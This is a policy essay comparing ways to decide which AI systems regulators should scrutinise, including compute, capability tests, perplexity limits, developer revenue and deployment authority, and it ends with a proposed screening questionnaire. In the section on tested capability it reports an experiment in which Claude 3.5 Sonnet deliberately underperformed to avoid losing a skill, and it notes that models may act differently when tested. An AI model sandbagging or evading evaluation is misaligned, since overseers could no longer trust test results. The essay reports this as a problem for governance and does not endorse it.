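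Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run the model. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system in 5% of its attempts, and its user can easily see whether an attempt has worked. Sixty attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^60). *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries repeatedly.

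This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more computation. It suggests adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. But most leading models now have such training, so the lower threshold might become the only one that matters.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on training compute alone and would use it at most as a first filter. To catch some of the models such a filter misses, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold for other reasons, such as its test results or number of users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold.

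### Tested capability

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and requires extra safeguards once it can. A developer worried about hacking, for example, might choose the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. It builds practice networks, gives the model tools and time, and counts how often the model gets in. If the success rate passes a set level, the developer must tighten its security or restrict access before going further. Many developers also set a lower level that prompts more testing, because a model can improve between tests.

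Of the three families of measures based on the model or its developer, capabilities come closest to measuring danger directly. The AI Act formally classifies a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption. California requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use but lets them choose the thresholds.

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that over the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI wants stricter federal rules, so it has an interest in describing the record this way. ARI (2026) also reports that the US government regularly prevents the release of frontier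 models using criteria it has not specified, so developers can't check in advance whether a model will pass.

Tests are also incomplete, since testers can find only the abilities they think to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes using computing power, not test results, to decide when developers must pause, and using tests to adjust the threshold over time.

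Even for a known ability, failure in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in 20. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 300 successes. A developer can allow for this by taking precautions before it is sure they are needed. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it had not established whether the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons and could not rule it out.

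A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove that skill, and it then deliberately did worse. The model is old and the situation was artificial, but a dangerous-capability test creates a similar incentive, since a high score leads to restrictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become even more aware of tests (quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim, 2026). If so, test scores will become less reliable as models become more capable.

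### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki's own proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that did come next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

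A lower score means better predictions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If the company used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with fewer than about 2.2 for the latest models.

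Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. Pachocki does not name a first limit, but expects important new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

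Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity stays the same.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these drawbacks in detail.

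Kaplan first objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison with o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

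The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have missed almost all the progress between those models. The figures have improved a great deal since then, so pretraining matters again.

Kaplan also warns that a developer could, with very little effort, make its figure worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer might have a good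 technical reason for a change in training methods that also conveniently worsens the score.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of sets of practice tasks and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

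Comparing different companies' models is also hard, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log-probabilities that add up to −120. If one model splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of this difference, if everyone used the same test text.

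Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a flawed limit could be improved later. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is a much more direct sign of danger than the ability to predict text.

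### Developer size

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California applies this condition on top of its compute threshold and counts the revenue of affiliated companies. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

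Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. If two companies trained identical models, and one had revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million, only the first would need a safety framework. Exempting the second is a sensible way to spare small companies some paperwork, but it does not make that company's model any safer.

The case for regulating companies is stronger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Many safety measures belong to the company, such as how it protects its models' weights, what it lets agents do on its servers and whether employees can safely report problems. Duties on the company also avoid disputes about when a model has changed enough to count as new, and they still apply if a new training method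 makes the compute threshold obsolete.

The main objection to using developer size is that small developers can build influential models. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small by some ordinary measures, such as number of employees. A rule based on size alone would also cover a huge retailer that only experiments with AI. Requiring both high revenue and a model above the compute threshold, as California does, would exclude that retailer. But it also misses more cases, because a developer avoids the heaviest duties by falling below either threshold.

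### One model, many deployments

Suppose a supermarket and a water company buy access to the same model. The supermarket uses it to suggest recipes, and the water company connects it to the chlorine pumps. The model's training compute, test scores, perplexity and developer are the same in both places, so a regulator can't use them, however accurately measured, to tell that the water plant needs more attention than the recipe assistant. Any threshold based on these measures would cover both deployments or neither.

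Duties on the developer can still help, because a more reliable model makes fewer mistakes wherever people use it. But the water company decides whether the model can override the safety system, and the developer may not know that the plant is a customer.

Some dangerous deployments don't use an advanced model. The AI closest to industrial equipment is usually a specialised predictive model, and the sepsis warning tool was a fairly simple statistical one. Such systems are far below 10^25 operations and would show no catastrophic abilities in any test.

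Training compute and tested capability are much better suited to an unreleased model, since a rule can use them before the model has any outside users. Revenue is less dependable, because a laboratory can be well funded without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company before it had any customers.

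## Measures based on what a deployment can do, compared on the same cases

The supermarket and the water company bought the same model, so a regulator can only tell them apart by looking at the deployments. It could ask what each system is for (function), what it can do without a person's approval (authority), and how many organisations rely on it and how quickly they could replace it (dependence).

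### Function: the AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act is a detailed attempt to regulate by function. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, there are two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page, from a non-profit that hosts a copy of the Act, gives the full list, which includes:

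- biometrics, such as identifying people remotely or recognising their emotions
- safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- education, including admissions, grading and monitoring exams
- employment, including filtering job applications and deciding on promotion or dismissal
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency triage
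- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

Only the entry on elections depends on contact with the public. It leaves out campaign software if voters are not directly exposed to its output. The employment entry covers a tool that ranks applicants even if they never see the ranking.

A listed system can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act allows this for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work a person has already finished, for spotting departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, and for preparatory work. None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling them, so it can't qualify as preparatory work, even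 if a recruiter makes the decision. Vendors decide for themselves whether an exception applies, and must document their assessment before they sell the system.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Software that advises an ambulance dispatcher is therefore in the same class as software that sends ambulances on its own.

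The duties attached to the list do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

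The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". A system now has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience do not count. A chlorine controller sold to the water plant as a way to keep water safe is probably covered. If the supplier sold the same controller as a way to save chemicals, it could argue that the controller isn't covered, though a wrong dose would be just as harmful.

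A list of uses works poorly for a system with no fixed use. A general-purpose agent might both sort CVs and order office furniture. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the Act's final text, but some doubts remain, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as educational.

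The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm PLMJ objects that this blurs the AI Act's distinction between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. A practical difficulty is that if most general assistants become high-risk because someone could use them to sort CVs, the category will no longer help a regulator decide which ones to inspect. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

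### Authority: what a system can do before anyone approves it

Authority has four parts, each of which needs different evidence.

| Part | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What records, accounts and equipment can the system read, change or delete? | Settings for every key and account it can use |
| Unapproved steps | How much can it do before a person has to agree? | Logs of actions and approvals |
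| Reversibility | Can the company undo each kind of action, and how quickly? | A recent test in which staff restored the data or equipment |
| Outside reach | Can it send messages, spend money or run commands outside the company? | Network rules and a list of connected services |

The parts matter most in combination. An agent can take 500 unapproved steps in a disposable copy of a database and do little harm, but a single unapproved step can do a lot of harm if it sends money abroad. A regulator could therefore start by asking whether the system can do anything irreversible, or anything that affects outsiders, without a person approving it first.

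Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring a related property, agency, inside the model. They divide it into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how long it keeps trying when something blocks it). They would train simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate each dimension from the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it works. Software could then adjust the activations until the estimate reached a chosen level.

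If this worked, regulators could require tests before deployment, ban agents with readings above a fixed ceiling and set different limits for different industries. Boddy and Joseph suggest, for example, that an agent in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for the sake of reliability. Insurers could also charge more for agents with higher readings.

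They acknowledge that their proposal still needs experiments. Even a perfect version would measure a model's tendencies rather than the access a company has given it. An agent that scored low on all three dimensions could still wipe a database by mistake if its credentials allowed deletion. The method also suits laboratories better than customers, because laboratories can see their models' activations and most customers can't.

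Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and that regulators need ongoing information about what agents do, not just reports from before they went on sale. They also find a gap in the AI Act. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design ways for people to oversee them, but doesn't clearly require the companies that use the systems to put those measures in place, even though those companies usually set the permissions.

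A single setting can change how much autonomy an agent has. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight agent platforms on six features, including security, where the software runs and level of autonomy. Its five autonomy levels range from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to an agent that runs continuously without oversight. OpenClaw is designed for level two, where a person approves each action, but many users choose "allow always", which in effect moves it to level four. An inspector who relied on the product's design would underestimate its autonomy for those users. Because the scheme classifies platforms rather than individual installations, it is more useful to someone choosing a product than to a regulator checking how a company has set one up.

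Permissions can also change after an inspection. Suppose an inspector certifies an agent's permissions, and each day afterward there is a 1% chance that someone widens them. The chance that the certificate is out of date is 26% after 30 days and 97% after a year.

A regulator could avoid this problem by certifying a ceiling on the agent's permissions instead of the daily settings. The company would declare the most the agent may do, and access controls that the agent can't change would enforce that limit. Staff could adjust permissions freely below the ceiling but would have to report any plan to raise the ceiling itself. The company's own security team could check the ceiling every day, its cloud provider could confirm some of the settings, and an auditor or insurer could examine samples of the logs.

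A regulator could do much less of this checking itself. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025 and that it struggles to match the salaries technical specialists can earn elsewhere. A company can know an agent's authority before deploying it. Outsiders can verify that authority only if the company cooperates or the law lets them inspect, but they can check much more easily whether the agent faces consumers.

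### Dependence: how many rely on a system, and for how long

Counting a system's customers is only half of measuring dependence. It also matters how long they would need to replace the system and how long they could manage without it. A rough measure of the disruption if the system stopped is:

disruption ≈ number of organisations × (time to replace the system − time they can manage without it)

If customers can manage without a system for longer than it would take to replace, the disruption is zero. Suppose 300 hospitals share a model that would take 21 days to replace, and they can work safely without it for one day. Losing it would cause 6,000 hospital-days of disruption. A tool for writing advertisements might have 5,000 customers who could each replace it in a day and manage without it for a week. Losing it would cause no disruption by this measure, although it has almost 17 times as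 many customers.

The AI Act already uses the number of business users as a measure in one place, Annex XIII. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must consider the annex's seven criteria when it designates a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. Most concern the model itself, including its size, training data, test results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are its reach among businesses and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

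That number is only loosely related to dependence, because it counts businesses that have access to a model, including those that tried it only once. The 300 hospitals fall far short of it. Annex XIII also has no criterion for how quickly customers could switch, unlike the EU's rules for suppliers to financial firms, described earlier. The presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission still has to decide about the model as a whole.

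Bommasani and colleagues suggest that counting commercial users could identify models with "broad dependence that may pose systemic risk". They point out that American banking law similarly singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets. But unlike a bank, which knows its assets, a developer that sells through resellers may not know who its final customers are. Dependence also becomes visible only after customers have adopted a system, when it may already be hard to replace. And a measure of disruption depends on people noticing the failure, so it can understate the harm from a shared mistake that goes unnoticed for months.

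### Every measure on the seven cases

The comparison below assumes that the recipe assistant, the coding agent and the hospitals all use a leading model from a large developer. The companion chatbot runs on a small start-up's own model, and the applicant ranking and the water plant use specialised models from smaller suppliers. "Facing consumers" means that members of the public operate the system. The thresholds are the EU's 10^25 operations for compute, a dangerous level of hacking ability for capability, and $500 million in annual revenue for developer size. Function is judged by Annex III and the Act's rules for regulated products.

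| Measure | Companion chatbot | Recipe assistant | Coding agent | Applicant ranking | Water plant controls | Unreleased model | Shared hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing consumers | Caught | Caught (false alarm) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Training compute | Missed | Caught (false alarm) | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Tested capability | Missed | Caught (false alarm) | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
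| Developer size | Missed | Caught (false alarm) | Caught | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Caught |
| Function | Missed | Rightly left out | Missed | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| Authority | Missed | Rightly left out | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Unclear |
| Dependence | Missed | Rightly left out | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Caught |

This table is only an illustration. Seven chosen cases can't show how often a measure is wrong across an economy, and different cases or assumptions would change the entries.

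The rows for compute, capability and developer size are almost identical because a leading model from a large company usually exceeds all three thresholds. If the start-up's chatbot used such a model, these measures would cover it too. They also cover the hospital model, but for a reason that has little to do with its use in a hospital, and extra safeguards against hacking won't help a doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis. It is unclear whether the unreleased model's developer meets the size threshold, because it may have no revenue yet.

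The ranking tool's authority is hard to judge. It has no formal authority because a recruiter makes every decision, but if the recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 950 without anyone's approval. A regulator would need to know how recruiters use the list, which can't be learned from the software's permissions. The dependence measure would catch the tool only if enough employers used it.

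For the water plant, function is uncertain because of how a safety component is defined. Dependence is unclear because only one company uses the system, but a whole town may drink the water and have no other supplier. If staff can run the plant by hand, losing the AI might cause little disruption.

The hospital model's function varies between hospitals. Annex III covers emergency triage, and some diagnostic software counts as a high-risk medical device, but drafting routine letters falls into neither category. The model's authority also varies, from only advising doctors to ordering drugs itself.

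Measures based on function and dependence both fail to identify the unreleased model, because laboratory research is not on the Annex III list and no outside organisation relies on the model yet.

Only the consumer test covers the companion chatbot. The chatbot can only talk, no organisation depends on it, and companionship is not on the EU's list in Annex III. That list includes emotion recognition, so a companion that judged a teenager's mood from their voice might be covered. Lawmakers could also add companionship to a list of functions, which is close to what California did in SB 243. But a regulator that dropped the consumer test without replacing it would no longer cover this product.

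### A combined rule

Since each measure misses something, a regulator could use several. It would begin with a short questionnaire, which most companies could complete in a few minutes:

1. Does the system make or influence decisions about individuals in a listed area, such as jobs, credit or health care?
2. Can it do anything irreversible, control equipment that could injure someone, or affect outsiders before a person approves?
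3. Do many organisations rely on it, and would they struggle to replace it quickly?
4. Do members of the public hold open-ended conversations with it, and are children or people in crisis likely to be among them?

A company that answers "no" to everything would only have to keep a record of its answers. A "yes" to any of the first three questions would lead to a closer review, with duties that fit the answer. For function, these could include human review, a way to appeal and tests for unequal error rates. For authority, they could include an enforced ceiling on permissions, approval of irreversible actions and tested backups. A supplier that many organisations depend on might have to report failures and help its customers prepare to switch.

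A "yes" to the fourth question would trigger separate consumer duties, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI, responding properly to talk of suicide and protecting minors. These duties would apply regardless of the other answers.

| Case | Answers of "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Vulnerable users | Consumer duties |
| Recipe assistant | None | A record of the answers |
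| Coding agent | Authority | Review |
| Applicant ranking | Function | Review |
| Water plant controls | Authority | Review |
| Unreleased model | Authority | Review, with training compute as an early warning |
| Shared hospital model | Dependence, and function at some hospitals | Review |

The rule is built around these cases, so it should work on them. The images made with Grok are a fairer test. Grok's account published them without anyone's approval, and nobody can fully remove an image from the internet, so the second question should catch the deployment. But a company might not think of posting a picture as an irreversible action unless the questionnaire listed it as an example.

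Some harms call for a ban rather than a review. The European Union used the Omnibus to prohibit AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. It applies regardless of who the customers are, but it doesn't cover pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts, which probably include many of the bikini images made with Grok.

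In the earlier invented example, 60 of 1,000 deployments are dangerous. Suppose each questionnaire costs $200 and each full review $20,000. If the questionnaire flags 54 of the dangerous deployments and 188 of the 940 harmless ones, screening all 1,000 and fully reviewing those flagged would cost about $5 million, or $93,000 for each dangerous deployment found. Reviewing all 600 consumer-facing deployments would cost $12 million and find only 24 dangerous ones, at $500,000 each. Nobody has tested such a questionnaire, so its real accuracy could be far lower.

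A regulator could estimate the questionnaire's accuracy by reviewing a random sample of the deployments it cleared. If the questionnaire had missed six dangerous deployments, a sample of 50 would have about a one in three chance of including at least one. If it had missed 30, the chance would be about 87%. Random reviews therefore have a good chance of revealing a badly flawed questionnaire, and they can also find some of the dangerous deployments it missed.

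### Objections to the combined rule

A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small company. A $20,000 review is 4% of revenue for a business that earns $500,000 a year, but 0.004% for one that earns $500 million. The EU had this problem in mind when it passed the Omnibus, which simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Exempting small companies entirely would be a mistake, because a start-up's agent can delete a customer's records as thoroughly as a large company's can. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of the laws in California and New York, which concentrate on large developers. It would be better to let small companies avoid the review by reducing the danger. A company that buys a coding tool that works only on a copy of its database and can't reach anything else can truthfully answer "no" to the second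 question. Suppliers could make such settings the default. Some small companies still couldn't afford a review, and paying for it with public money might cost less than the harm.

Words such as "many" and "quickly" also give officials room to treat similar companies differently. The uncertainty can last a long time. The AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by February 2, 2026, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until May. A regulator could limit its own discretion by publishing numerical thresholds and worked examples, giving reasons for its decisions and letting companies appeal. Officials would still have to judge some things that no number can settle, such as whether a recruiter really considers the applications at the bottom of a list. A simple consumer test avoids arguments about such judgements only by leaving these factors out.

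Companies could also try to game the questions by dividing one powerful agent into five weaker ones that pass work to each other, or by having an employee click "approve" thousands of times a day without reading anything. A supplier might sell through resellers to keep its customer count low. Regulators could respond by assessing the chain of agents together, checking how long people spend on approvals, and counting customers reached through resellers.

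Disclaimers are harder to deal with. Under the amended AI Act, a customer that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties, and the original supplier must help it comply. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original supplier owes no such help if it has clearly told customers not to adapt the system this way. This encourages suppliers to include the warning and leave customers without the technical information they need. Heavy penalties for false answers would deter some gaming, but only if random inspections made discovery reasonably likely.

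The last objection is that banks, hospitals and manufacturers already answer to their own regulators and would have to prove the same thing twice. The European Union addressed this in the Omnibus by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection. The combined rule could likewise accept a review by a medical or aviation regulator in place of a new one. The company would need to show that the other regulator had examined the AI itself, including its permissions.
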